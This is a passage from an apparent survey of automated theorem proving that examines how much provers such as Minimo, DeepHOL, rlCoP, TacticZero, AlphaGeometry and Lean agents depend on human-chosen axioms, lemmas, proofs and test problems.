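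Minimo applies induction backward, taking the property to prove from the goal. If the goal is 0 + n = n for every n, the rule leaves two smaller goals, one for zero and one for the successor. Applying induction forward would require the agent to choose a property out of infinitely many. Working backward makes simple inductions much easier to find, but it doesn't help when an induction only works for a more general statement than the goal.

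Equality is less visible. The printed axioms include no rules for reasoning about it, yet a Minimo proof in the same paper uses two steps called eq_symm and rewrite. These match steps that Poesia and Goodman built into the Peano environment, which has three for equality:

- eq_refl proves a = a for any object a.
- eq_symm turns a proof of a = b into a proof of b = a.
- rewrite uses a proof of a = b to replace one occurrence of a with b in another statement.

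The second, eq_symm, follows from the other two, because using a = b to replace the first a in a = a gives b = a. So eq_symm is a lemma that people supplied, though it saves only one step each time. Minimo starts with at least this one lemma, even though it can't store lemmas of its own.

Even the wording of an axiom can guide a search. In the school-algebra experiments, Poesia and Goodman wrote a + b = b + a so that it applies only to a sum the agent has already built. If the agent has ten numbers available and one of them is a sum, this version gives it one possible action, while a version that applied to any two numbers would give it 100. Poesia and Goodman say the broader version represents the property more faithfully, but they chose the narrower one because people tend to use the property when a sum is already in front of them.

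It isn't clear how much of Minimo's success depends on this guidance. Poesia and colleagues compared runs with and without hindsight relabeling, but not runs with and without the marks.

### One textbook theorem in two systems

Ota and colleagues supplied much less: three axioms and modus ponens, with no marks, no rules for "and" or "or", and no way to make temporary assumptions. They tested their agent on Kleene problems collected for Minimo, but the two success rates aren't directly comparable because the same theorem can be a very different problem in each system.

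Three of the Kleene theorems that Poesia and colleagues print restate rules that Minimo already has. For example, one theorem says that if A and B are equivalent, then B implies A. This is one of Minimo's elimination rules for "if and only if", so the proof only has to cite it.

In the Hilbert system, the same theorem becomes

¬((A → B) → ¬(B → A)) → (B → A)

This is one of the problems that GPT-5 solved only with the agent's lemmas. To see why it is harder, write P for A → B and Q for B → A, so that the goal is ¬(P → ¬Q) → Q. One derivation goes as follows:

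1. The first axiom gives ¬Q → (P → ¬Q).
2. Seven uses of the first two axioms, joined by modus ponens, give X → ¬¬X for any X.
3. Two more axioms chain these results together, giving ¬Q → ¬¬(P → ¬Q).
4. The third axiom reverses this implication and removes a negation from each side, which gives the goal.

The derivation uses 11 axioms and ten applications of modus ponens, for a total of 21 actions. A shorter derivation may exist, but the Hilbert system has no equivalent of Minimo's single step.

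The scoring differs too.

| | Minimo | Agent of Ota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives | Ready-made, with their own rules | Expanded into implication and falsehood |
| Temporary assumptions | Allowed | Not available |
| Test procedure | A search aimed at each theorem, with up to 2,000 expansions | A check of whether the theorem is among those found in training |

A higher success rate for one agent could reflect easier rules or a more lenient test. Comparing the learning methods would require running both agents with the same rules and the same amount of computing.

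### Axioms chosen with hindsight

The Hilbert system is bare, but it is still a product of human research. Ota and colleagues point out that it is sound and complete, meaning it proves every formula of propositional logic that is true in all cases and no others. Logicians had to search for small sets of axioms with this property. Without the third axiom, for instance, the agent could never prove ((A → B) → A) → A, which is true in all cases.

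Choosing the axioms for arithmetic and group theory involved even more selection. *Peano Arithmetic*, a reference page by orthonormal on the AI Alignment Forum, dates Giuseppe Peano's axioms for the natural numbers to 1889. People had been adding and multiplying for thousands of years by then, and Peano knew which theorems he wanted. He looked for a short list of assumptions that would give them. The group axioms came after mathematicians had spent decades studying particular groups, such as the ways of rearranging the solutions of an equation.

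A small change to a good set of axioms can ruin it. Suppose someone replaced a · b = b · a in Minimo's group theory with a · b = a. The identity element e satisfies e · b = b, but the new axiom gives e · b = e. Every b would then equal e, so the theory would describe only a single object. An agent that starts from the usual axioms doesn't have to rule out such theories itself.

Minimo's group axioms include a · b = b · a, so they describe only abelian groups. This leaves out many of the groups that made the subject interesting, such as the rotations of a cube, where the order of two turns usually matters. It also makes the theory simpler. An equation holds in every abelian group exactly when each variable appears equally often on both sides, counting an inverse as −1. Without commutativity, the order of the symbols matters too. The theorem that a group is commutative if a · a = e for every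 a is worth proving for groups in general, but it is trivial in Minimo's theory because its conclusion is an axiom.

The arithmetic is also weaker than Peano's, because it has no axiom that zero is not a successor. The equations for addition and multiplication, together with induction, would all hold even if 0 were the only number and 0 = s(0). The agent therefore can't prove that any two numbers are different, including 0 and 1. This matters little for the ten test theorems, but it puts much of number theory out of reach, however long the agent searches.

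These selections don't give the agent any proofs, but they affect what we can conclude from its success. Minimo is evidence about learning in theories that people already knew to be fruitful, and much weaker evidence that a machine could find such theories on its own.

### Tests that reward familiar mathematics

The test theorems come from the same tradition as the axioms. According to *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025), the Natural Number Game has 79 levels with 74 different statements. The statements concern simple objects close to Lean's foundations and have reasonably short proofs, so they are convenient for a new prover but unrepresentative of mathematics.

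The game and Minimo also share a convention. Both define addition by working on the second number, as the rules quoted in *Proving 1+1=2 and other advanced theorems* (2023) confirm. They could equally have worked on the first:

0 + m = m

s(n) + m = s(n + m)

The second equation is the theorem that only Minimo's final agent proved. Under this convention it would have been an axiom, and n + 0 = n, which is an axiom in Minimo, would have needed a proof by induction. The difficulty of a test theorem can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice in the axioms.

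A more serious objection is that all these tests reward agreement with human taste. Kleene chose theorems he thought students of logic should know, and the game's designers chose theorems that teach people to use Lean. The second measure in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* replaces a fixed list with a language model's ratings, but these models learned about mathematics from people. A prover that developed a rich theory of an operation nobody had studied would score close to zero on the lists, and a language model might well rate its theorems as pointless.

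In Ota and colleagues' work, for example, the lemma Thm2 helped GPT-5 prove one of the Kleene problems, although discovering it had added nothing to the agent's own score on them. Testing whether a lemma helps another prover depends less on taste than judging whether it looks useful. But Ota and colleagues still relied on Kleene for the theorems that GPT-5 had to prove.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), an essay critical of automated proving, defends human taste as the right standard. It extends a 1979 argument that a proof is valuable because people read it, discuss it and build on it. Even a wrong proof can be valuable if refuting it leads to new mathematics. On this view, knowing that a proof exists is of little use if nobody can read it, and a machine's unfamiliar theorems would be worth little until people had absorbed them.

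This is a reasonable account of why people do mathematics, but whether a prover needs a human library is a question about the prover's ability. A lemma that no person would appreciate can still improve that ability, as Thm2 did. A test based on human taste suits the aim of producing mathematics for people, but a low score is ambiguous evidence of what a machine can do alone, because the prover might be weak or might have learned mathematics that people do not value.

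The printed test lists contain oddities. Poesia and colleagues write that they used 35 theorems from Kleene, but their appendix lists 30, and two of these, 9a and 9b, are identical. In the arithmetic list, the entries named for "the successor of n is n + 1" and "zero times a number is zero" have the same statement.

These may be misprints that had no effect on the experiments. If the lists are accurate, there are 29 different logic theorems, three of which restate supplied rules, and nine different arithmetic theorems. If Ota and colleagues' 30 problems include the same duplicate, their agent found eight or nine of 29 different theorems, so its score would be 28% or 31% instead of 30%.

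### Choices that a stricter test could vary

Some human choices are unavoidable, because a measurement needs fixed axioms and an outside test. If a prover could change its axioms, it could add every theorem it failed to prove, or adopt a contradiction and prove everything. If it also chose its own test problems, it could raise its score with endless variations on a · e = a. Ota and colleagues checked their agent against Kleene for a similar reason, since proving many theorems doesn't guarantee that any are meaningful to people.

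Researchers can vary these choices and check whether the results hold. They could remove Minimo's forward and backward marks, define addition on the first number, or drop commutativity from the group axioms. They could also replace the rules for the connectives with the three Hilbert axioms. Poesia and colleagues released code that selects a theory by name, so many of these tests would mainly require a new set of axioms. If Minimo stopped improving without the marks, the people who wrote them would deserve some of the credit for its progress.

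Another option is to rename the symbols so that a prover can't rely on what it has read about them. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) did this with 68 problems from the Natural Number Game. A program altered the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems at six levels of noise, from the original names to completely random strings. Five language models received the altered axioms, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics, and tried each problem five times at each level. Lean checked their proofs.

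All five models took significantly longer when the names had changed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved significantly fewer problems. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no statistically significant drop, which Li interprets as evidence that these models reason from logical structure. That may be right, but a small test can miss a real drop, and the p-value for GPT-5 was 0.086, not far from the usual threshold of 0.05. The renamed problems also keep the structure of arithmetic, so a model could recognize arithmetic without the names, although Li saw no model do so explicitly.

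*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) includes a milder version that renames only the variables and hypotheses in a Lean theorem. Operations and theorems keep their familiar names, so this tests whether a prover is sensitive to wording more than whether it can prove theorems without prior knowledge.

Renaming symbols is a useful control for pretrained models, but it would reveal little about Minimo. Its network starts with random parameters, so it has no prior associations with "+" or any other symbol. The human knowledge is in what the axioms state, which renaming doesn't change.

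Removing that knowledge would require unfamiliar axioms, and Li suggests entirely new axiomatic systems as a more rigorous test. Researchers could build them by drawing a few short equations at random and discarding any set that forces all objects to be equal. They could also draw the test statements at random before training starts, then run a conventional automated prover for a long time to find which ones are provable. No one would then be choosing theorems by taste, although the test would favor theorems that conventional provers can prove.

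The results could still be hard to interpret. Aksenov and colleagues argue that no choice of definitions can compress most of formal mathematics by much. If so, many random theories would have few useful lemmas, and an agent that gained nothing from a library there might still gain a lot from one in arithmetic. An agent that stopped improving on random axioms might also have a weak learning method, or it might have run out of short proofs to find. Running the conventional prover on both kinds of theory would help to separate these explanations by showing how many theorems it could prove in each.

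## Experiments that remove human proofs but keep human definitions and problems

Several groups have trained provers on human definitions and theorem statements but no human proofs, which is another way to measure what people contribute to a prover. Most of these provers date from 2018 to 2024 and are weak by current standards, so the differences between training conditions are more informative than their scores.

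### HOL Light's library without its proofs

The most direct comparison comes from Google Research and uses a prover called DeepHOL. It works in HOL Light, the proof assistant in which mathematicians checked the proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. The first version of DeepHOL learned mostly from human proofs. *HOLIST* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) reported that it could also train without them, but the resulting models were worse. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019, revised 2020) then presented a method that removed most of this disadvantage. It calls the runs without human proofs "Zero".

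The researchers used a part of HOL Light's library that covers topology, calculus, real and complex analysis, and related subjects. They trained the prover on 10,214 theorems, giving it the statements but not the proofs, and measured its progress on a validation set of another 3,225. When attempting any theorem, the prover could use the definitions and theorems that came earlier in the library as premises, whether or not it had proved them itself.

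At each step, the prover picks one of a few dozen tactics and a list of premises to use with it. A neural network ranks the tactics and the premises. For example, to prove that x + 0 = x for every x, the prover can choose a tactic that applies a known theorem to the goal, with the principle of induction as the premise. This leaves a base case and an induction step, and an arithmetic tactic proves both. Choosing premises is much harder than choosing tactics, because there are about 10,000 possible premises at a typical step.

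The prover is trained by reinforcement learning. Up to 2,000 copies of it attempt the practice theorems, guided by the current network. Each proof they find becomes training data for the network, and the copies try again with the improved version. One run lasted five days and used more than 25 years of processor time.

The loop needs some early successes because the network learns from new proofs. But a network with random parameters chooses premises more or less at random, and a handful drawn from 10,000 rarely includes the right ones. In this form the loop stalled, and the final network proved only 7.0% of the validation theorems. In the *HOLIST* experiments, HOL Light's built-in prover for first-order logic had proved 6.1% with no premises and no learning.

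### Finding premises by shared symbols

Bansal and colleagues got the loop moving with tf-idf, a standard method for searching documents. It treats the current goal as the search query and the library's theorems as the documents. Each symbol has the weight

log(N / n)

where N is the number of theorems in the library and n is the number that contain the symbol. In a library of 10,000 theorems, a symbol that appears in 8,000 of them has a weight of about 0.22, while a symbol for orthogonal matrices that appears in only 50 has a weight of about 5.3. The similarity score multiplies the weights from the two statements, so sharing the rare symbol counts over 500 times as much as sharing the common one.

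The prover adds the premises that tf-idf ranks highest to those that the network scores highest. Many of the added premises are irrelevant, but a few irrelevant premises do little harm. When Bansal and colleagues added four random premises to successful steps that used HOL Light's first-order tactic, 97% of the steps still worked, but only 6% did when they added 32.

After finding a proof, the program prunes it. It removes a premise from a step, runs the step again, and leaves the premise out if the result is the same. The network then trains on the premises that remain. It also trains on the discarded ones as examples of what to rank lower, so it doesn't learn to choose premises that were in a proof by chance and contributed nothing.

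The table shows the share of validation theorems proved. The last column counts a theorem if any version of the network proved it during the run.

| Training | Final network | At any point in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human proofs only (best earlier system) | 49.95% | – |
| Loop without human proofs or tf-idf | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Loop without human proofs, with tf-idf | 56.3% | 64.2% |
| Loop with human proofs, without tf-idf | 59.5% | 68.2% |
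| Loop with human proofs and tf-idf | 59.9% | 69.1% |

Without tf-idf, a crude comparison of symbols, human proofs raised the final score from 7.0% to 59.5%. With tf-idf, they raised it only from 56.3% to 59.9%, or about 116 more theorems. Human proofs therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing the network which premises to try early on, and tf-idf could provide most of that guidance once the prover had the human library of statements.

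The loop without human proofs also beat the best system trained by imitation alone. This comparison is less controlled, because the loop could keep generating new examples on thousands of processors, while the imitation-trained system had a fixed set.

The gap between the two loops may be small partly because they used the same search method and network design, which could have limited both scores to a similar maximum. Bansal and colleagues treat the score with human proofs as an indication of that maximum. A stronger design might benefit more from human proofs, or might need them even less.

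Human proofs also had a minor role in the design of the "Zero" runs. Bansal and colleagues chose among three versions of tf-idf by checking how well each recovered the premises people had used. The best version placed only 15% of those premises in its top 16 and 31% in its top 128, so most of the skill at choosing premises had to come from learning. When the prover learned tactics but took all its premises from tf-idf, it proved 43% of the validation theorems at some point in the run, compared with 64% for the full method.

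### What the statements give away

A library stripped of its proofs still contains much of their structure. People who formalize a long proof break it into lemmas and prove them in order, so the statements just before a major theorem often outline its proof. In the earlier example of a + b = b + a, a library would first list the two lemmas that the induction needs. A prover that can cite both doesn't have to think of them or prove them.

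The experiment therefore separates the effect of human proofs from that of the rest of the library, but it doesn't separate the effect of definitions from that of lemmas. That would take another run in which the prover could cite the human definitions but only the theorems it had already proved itself.

The method for finding premises also depends on human definitions. It can identify theorems about orthogonal matrices because someone gave those matrices a name, which appears in the theorems. If a program replaced every defined symbol with its full definition, down to the basic symbols of the logic, nearly every theorem would contain the same few symbols. A symbol that appears in every theorem has n = N and a weight of log(1) = 0, so sharing it would provide no information about which premises to try.

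However, tf-idf only requires related theorems to share distinctive symbols, no matter who chose them. A bare-axiom prover that introduced its own definitions could search its own library the same way, though the results would depend on how well those definitions grouped related facts.

### Learning how to search

Two other provers learned from human problems without human proofs. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) introduced the earlier one, rlCoP. It works in first-order logic and proves a theorem by assuming it is false and deriving a contradiction. At each step, it connects the current goal to a matching part of an axiom or its own partial proof.

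Most provers of this kind follow a search order that people designed, such as trying all short proofs before longer ones. Kaliszyk and colleagues removed this order, which left a prover that makes random choices and can apply an unhelpful rule forever. Given the rule that P(x) implies P(x + 1), for instance, it might go from P(0) to P(1), P(2) and so on while missing an immediate contradiction. The researchers then added Monte Carlo tree search, which Minimo later used, and trained a policy and a value estimate on the prover's own attempts.

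The problems came from Mizar, a large formal library, with 29,272 used for training and 3,252 for testing. Every prover could take up to 200,000 steps per problem.

| Prover | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 431 |
| Tree search without learning | 804 |
| Standard prover with a human-designed search order | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after training | 1,624 |

The trained prover, rlCoP, solved 42.1% more problems than the standard one. Each of its steps took about four times as long, but giving the standard prover more time would not have closed the gap. With 20 times as many steps, the standard prover solved 43% of the full set of training and test problems, while rlCoP solved 50% of the test problems.

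People still wrote the definitions and theorems, and each problem came with its own list of axioms, so rlCoP never had to search a whole library for premises. Other automated provers had already solved every problem in the set, so none was far out of reach. Kaliszyk and colleagues also designed the features that represented each partial proof in the learning program, such as the number of open goals and short sequences of neighboring symbols.

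rlCoP's policy learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones. A later version, plCoP, improved significantly when its policy trained only on successes, according to *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020). A raw record of a failed search mostly shows choices that led nowhere, a problem that Minimo avoids by relabeling.

The second prover, TacticZero, learned more of the process. Wu, Norrish and colleagues (2021) trained it in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, to choose tactics and premises and to decide when to abandon one partial proof and return to another. They criticized DeepHOL for relying on tf-idf, a scoring method that people had designed, and TacticZero has no equivalent.

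The agent avoided stalling partly because it had fewer choices. Wu and colleagues gave it nine tactics, some of which do a lot of automatic reasoning, and 1,342 theorems already known to be provable with them. When attempting a theorem, it could cite only earlier results from the theories (named parts of the library, such as the one on lists) that the theorem mentions. This restriction takes the place of human-designed scoring, but it still depends on how people organized the library. The agent also received small rewards for partial progress, such as solving one of several subgoals.

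On 268 test theorems, TacticZero proved 132, while three conventional provers with learned premise selection proved 112 between them. TacticZero proved 71 theorems that all three missed, and missed 51 that at least one of them proved. Learning when to switch between partial proofs also helped. With the same learned choice of tactics and premises but a fixed search order, TacticZero proved at most 116.

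Both rlCoP and TacticZero show that a prover can learn by trial and error to beat human-designed search methods. Neither had a matching run that also learned from human proofs, so only the DeepHOL experiment measures how much those proofs add.

### Inventing the induction hypothesis

These three provers search for ways to use statements they already have, but some proofs need a new one, such as a more general statement to prove by induction. In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2025) trained a system to invent such statements, which they call induction predicates.

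Each of their 16,197 problems asks for a proof that two short programs produce the same sequence of integers. For example, one program computes the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 by adding up the numbers from 1 to x, and a faster one computes (x² + x)/2. If v(x) is the output of the first program, the useful predicate is

x² + x = 2 × v(x)

Applying the principle of induction to any predicate gives a true statement, so a bad predicate can waste time but can't lead to a false proof. The system runs the following loop:

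1. A neural network reads a problem and suggests 240 predicates or lists of predicates.
2. The program adds the matching induction statements to the problem and gives the standard prover Z3 a fifth of a second to solve it.
3. When Z3 succeeds, the program removes any predicates that the proof doesn't need, and stores the shortest successful list for each problem. Some runs also store the fastest.
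4. The network trains on the stored solutions, and the loop repeats.

Gauthier and Urban started the loop by generating predicates by brute force, keeping those that were true on a range of small numbers, and combining them at random. This alone solved 2,506 problems. After about three months on one machine, the total was 5,565. Three existing provers, CVC5, Vampire and Z3, together solved 2,265 with up to 60 seconds per problem.

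One solution shows why inventing statements matters. The problem is to prove, for every x, that

1 + (2 + 4 + … + 2x²) = x⁴ + x² + 1

Direct induction on x is awkward because the sum has x² terms. It has 9 terms when x is 3 and 16 when x is 4, so going from one case to the next adds seven terms at once, and the number keeps growing. The system instead found a statement about a sum of any length:

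1 + (2 + 4 + … + 2n) = n² + n + 1

Going from n to n + 1 now adds only one term, 2n + 2, to the left side, and the right side grows by the same amount. Setting n = x² gives the original problem. The system found this generalization without a human example.

In effect, the network also reused some of its discoveries across problems, even though the system doesn't keep a library of proved lemmas. During the first run, it found a predicate that relates the change in one sequence to the current value of another. Within ten rounds, the number of stored solutions with this pattern rose from 1 to 31.

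The comparison with existing provers overstates what learning added. Gauthier and Urban also tried a simple hand-written recipe, which uses the equation to be proved as the predicate, for one or several consecutive values of x. Together, runs with this recipe and the existing provers solved 5,079 problems, only about 500 fewer than the learned system. But the learned system solved 1,272 problems that those methods didn't, which brought the combined total to 6,351. There was no separate test set, so the results don't show how well the final network would do on new problems.

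Training used no human library of lemmas or proofs, but the sequences come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which people have compiled from many areas of mathematics. An earlier AI system wrote the programs, so no person chose the exact equations. The choice of sequences still reflects human interests, and recorded sequences are perhaps more likely than random ones to have a short formula and a short proof. Z3 also includes human-designed methods for arithmetic.

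### Synthetic proofs in geometry

Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry without human proofs or human problems. Many proofs in plane geometry need an auxiliary construction, such as an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained a language model to suggest these constructions and used a deduction engine for the rest of the proof.

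The training data came from random diagrams. The engine derived everything it could from each diagram, then traced each result back to the facts it depended on. Suppose a diagram contains triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint D of BC. The corresponding sides of triangles ABD and ACD are equal, so the engine can derive that the angles at B and C are equal. The theorem involves only A, B and C, but its proof uses D. The program therefore removes D from the problem and makes "construct the midpoint of BC" the first step of the proof.

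This method, which resembles hindsight relabeling, produced about 100 million different theorems, of which 9 million needed an auxiliary construction. The language model started with random parameters and trained only on these theorems. To solve a problem, the engine first derives what it can. If that isn't enough, the model generates a construction and the engine runs again.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The engine solved 14 on its own, 18 with human-written rules for adding constructions, and 25 with the language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) later identified an error in one of the 25 proofs, which lowers the total to 24.

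Synthetic proofs replaced human ones here, but people had already put a lot of geometry into the system. They wrote the list of constructions used to build diagrams, such as the centroid of a triangle. Trinh and colleagues credit these ready-made constructions with helping the system rediscover well-known theorems from random diagrams. A lack of such vocabulary limited AlphaProof, DeepMind's Lean prover. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, gaps in Mathlib's geometry made it impractical even to state many olympiad problems for it.

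People also wrote the engine's deduction rules, and some of these are substantial theorems. One is Thales's theorem, that an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, which would need its own proof if geometry were developed from basic axioms. AlphaGeometry therefore doesn't start from axioms alone, even though its language model was trained without human proofs.

Later work suggests that the olympiad results were due in large part to the engine. Duan and colleagues built a faster engine and added random points instead of points suggested by a language model. This solved 25 of the 30 problems, and a method that favors points where several lines or circles meet solved 28. They also tested the systems on 409 olympiad-level problems using the same 64-core machine, adding a graphics processor for AlphaGeometry's language model.

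| System | Share of 409 problems solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 43.3% |
| New engine with random points, 2,048 attempts | 49.9% |
| New engine with human-designed preferences, 2,048 attempts | 64.3% |

The table shows that good rules and a fast search can achieve a lot without any learning. It doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's language model was no better than chance, because AlphaGeometry had a much smaller search in this test than in its original one, and its engine was slower than the new one. Testing that would require combining the language model with the new engine.

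Older algebraic methods support the same conclusion. Wu's method turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined it with conventional deduction and solved 21 problems, again without learning, compared with AlphaGeometry's original 25. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

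AlphaGeometry's successor, AlphaGeometry2, improved both the human-designed and the learned parts of the system. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the formal language to cover moving points and equations between angles or lengths. The original language could express 66% of olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the extended one could express 88%. They also rebuilt the engine and trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems (84%), compared with 27 (54%) for the original, and the new engine alone solved 16. Some of its language models had already trained on human mathematics, while others started from scratch. The two kinds learned slightly different skills, and combining them increased the number of problems solved.

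AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 of the original problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) reports that TongGeometry, which guided its search with statistics from 196 human olympiad problems, also solved all 30. Because both systems got a perfect score, this test can't show whether the human examples gave TongGeometry an advantage.

Of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry2 didn't solve, six were outside its formal language. The other two call for techniques such as inversion, which maps circles and lines to circles and lines, and the engine has no rules for these techniques. Chervonyi and colleagues say that the system could in theory solve both problems without them, but the proofs would be longer and need more auxiliary constructions. More synthetic data of the same kind wouldn't add the missing rules, because the engine generates that data using only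 the rules it has.

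## Experiments that add or withhold lemmas

DeepHOL and TacticZero learned without human proofs, but they could cite lemmas that people had chosen to name. People name only a small share of the statements they prove, and they choose partly with human readers in mind, so a prover might do better with different lemmas. A strong language model might hardly need a library, since it can recall or rederive much of what a library contains. Researchers have tested both ideas by changing which lemmas a prover can use or look up.

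### Mining HOL Light for unnamed lemmas

In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) looked for useful statements that HOL Light's users had proved but never named. Checking the core library took almost 9 million basic inference steps, each of which proves a statement, but the library had only 2,239 named theorems. Flyspeck, the library behind the proof of the Kepler conjecture, took about 1.7 billion steps and had 23,323 named theorems.

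Earlier evidence suggested that people had not named the best statements. Libraries contained duplicates and weak versions of other theorems, while people repeatedly proved some strong statements without naming them. Automated provers also sometimes found much shorter proofs than people had, which showed that some theorems treated as hard followed easily from others. A prover has to rediscover an unnamed lemma every time it needs it, and near-duplicates can crowd out other theorems during premise selection.

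Kaliszyk and Urban's most successful score for core HOL Light was

Q = U × D / S

where D is the number of axioms and named theorems that the lemma's proof rests on, U is the number of named theorems that rely on the lemma, and S is the number of symbols in its statement. D and U count an item once for each route by which the proofs reach it. A high D means that a prover would find the lemma hard to derive again, and a high U means that many theorems need it. A lemma with D = 12, U = 5 and S = 10 scores 6, and a statement twice as long with the same D and U scores 3.

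The program names the lemma with the highest score and then recalculates the other scores. Anything built on the new lemma now counts it as one dependency instead of 12, so close variants of it lose most of their score.

Kaliszyk and Urban also tried PageRank and a score based on the library's citation graph. If a lemma has d dependencies and u uses, naming it replaces d × u links with d + u. With four dependencies and five uses, 20 links become 9, so later theorems have fewer premises on average.

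Kaliszyk and Urban added up to 10,000 mined lemmas to the core library. For each theorem, a learning program ranked the available premises, and conventional provers had 30 seconds to find a proof. All the methods together proved 65.4% of 1,954 theorems without mined lemmas and 77.9% with them. But many of the new proofs used a lemma from the theorem's own human proof, which could be just one step from the theorem. When Kaliszyk and Urban excluded such lemmas, the methods proved 68.9%.

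Even this test was slightly generous, because the lemmas' scores took account of later theorems that relied on them. The strictest test chose lemmas using only the proofs that came before each theorem. It was so slow that it covered only every tenth theorem. On those, adding the chosen lemmas raised the success rate from 61.7% to 64.8%, or about six more theorems out of roughly 195.

On a sample of 1,796 Flyspeck theorems, the share proved by the best combination of methods rose from 36.4% to 44.2%, a relative gain of 21.4%. Some of this came from better learning methods introduced at the same time. Kaliszyk and Urban thought the lemmas alone probably accounted for a gain of about 10%, and perhaps only 5%. They expected a larger effect in Flyspeck than in the core library, because several people had written Flyspeck quickly, while the core library was smaller and more polished.

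More lemmas helped only up to a point. Methods with no mined lemmas proved 28.8% of the Flyspeck sample, methods with 60,000 proved 36.8%, and methods with all of the roughly one million candidates proved 21.0%. These figures pool different numbers of settings, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the trade-off that added lemmas shorten proofs but create more options at each step.

The lemmas that helped were often trivial. One proof used 1 − a + a = 1, (−1) × (−1) = 1 and m + (−m) = 0, all of which follow easily from more general theorems in the library. Another used a statement almost identical to an existing theorem about multiplying a function by a constant. Kaliszyk and Urban suspected that this version helped because it avoided a notation that translates badly into first-order logic. Like the agent-made lemma Thm2, these statements were more useful to the prover than they would be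 in a textbook.

People had therefore left unnamed some lemmas that would have helped these provers, though the loss was small in a mature library. The experiment can't show that a machine could have managed without the theorems people chose to name, because the mined lemmas came from inside human proofs and the provers used them only in addition to the human-named theorems.

### Obvious facts that Mathlib lacks

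A library can also lack a fact entirely, even as a step in a longer proof. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for "folklore lemmas", which mathematicians use without comment but which Mathlib doesn't contain in a reusable form. They cite Terence Tao's experience of formalizing a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The interesting parts were fairly easy, and obvious steps, such as basic properties of independent random variables, took the longest.

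Missing lemmas also slow down a language model, because deriving a fact on the spot uses up part of its context window and adds steps where the proof can go wrong.

Liu and colleagues built a pipeline in which a language model reads a Mathlib file and proposes lemmas that seem to be missing. The pipeline then discards statements that a model judges false, repairs the Lean code for the rest until Lean accepts each statement as well formed, and tries to prove each one, with up to two rounds of corrections. It produced 4,028 well-formed statements from many areas of mathematics.

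Seven model configurations, including GPT-5.1 and several specialized provers, together proved 1,506 of these, or 37%. No single one proved more than about 19%, so the models differed a lot in which routine facts they could prove. Many of the unproved statements are probably true as well, since Liu and colleagues checked a sample and found 78% mathematically sound.

Mathlib has accepted a small, hand-picked set of the proved lemmas, which is good evidence that at least some of the gaps were real. But the number of missing lemmas doesn't show how much they would help a prover. To measure that, researchers could run the same prover on the same outside problems with and without the 1,506 proved lemmas added to Mathlib.

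The omissions also reflect how people choose what to include. Mathlib's contributors add facts mainly when a project needs them, and they can easily overlook facts they find obvious. A library that a prover wrote for itself might have fewer such gaps.

### Letting a strong model search Mathlib

If a prover depends heavily on a library, a tool for searching that library should help it a lot. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, measured this with the agent AxProverBase, in which a general-purpose language model writes a Lean proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The model can also keep notes on what it learned from failed attempts and search for information before each new attempt.

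Requena and colleagues added these parts one at a time to Claude Opus 4.5 and tested it on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a set of Lean problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Without feedback, the model solved only around 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts. Feedback in the form of Lean's error messages gave the largest improvement, and memory gave the next largest. Adding search to these two gave a smaller gain, which the paper shows only as a curve on a graph. A version of the complete agent with more reasoning time solved 54.7% of the full benchmark.

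This is weak evidence about the value of Mathlib. The search step combined a Mathlib search engine with ordinary web search, so the gain may have come from either. More importantly, the agent could cite any Mathlib theorem in every run, with or without the search tools. The experiment therefore measures how much looking up lemma names helps a model that already learned many of them in pretraining. Measuring the benefit of the lemmas themselves would require a run in which Lean rejected proofs that cited them.

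The errors suggest that looking things up helps the agent avoid citing names that don't exist. In the version with feedback but no notes or search, such a citation was the first error in 13% of failed attempts. In the complete agent, the share was 7%, and the number of these errors was 53% lower. The complete agent spent more of its attempts on the mathematics, although notes and search both contributed to this change.

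A model can also make errors because it misremembers a library. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro often tried to load files from older versions of Lean and Mathlib, or files that had never existed. This was the first error in 56% of Flash's failed attempts and 33% of Pro's, even though both models had search tools and the prompt stated the current version. The rates were about 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the Claude models proved roughly three times as many theorems. A prover that had built its own library would not have this problem, because it would learn each lemma's name as it added the lemma.

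### LEGO-Prover's single-use lemmas

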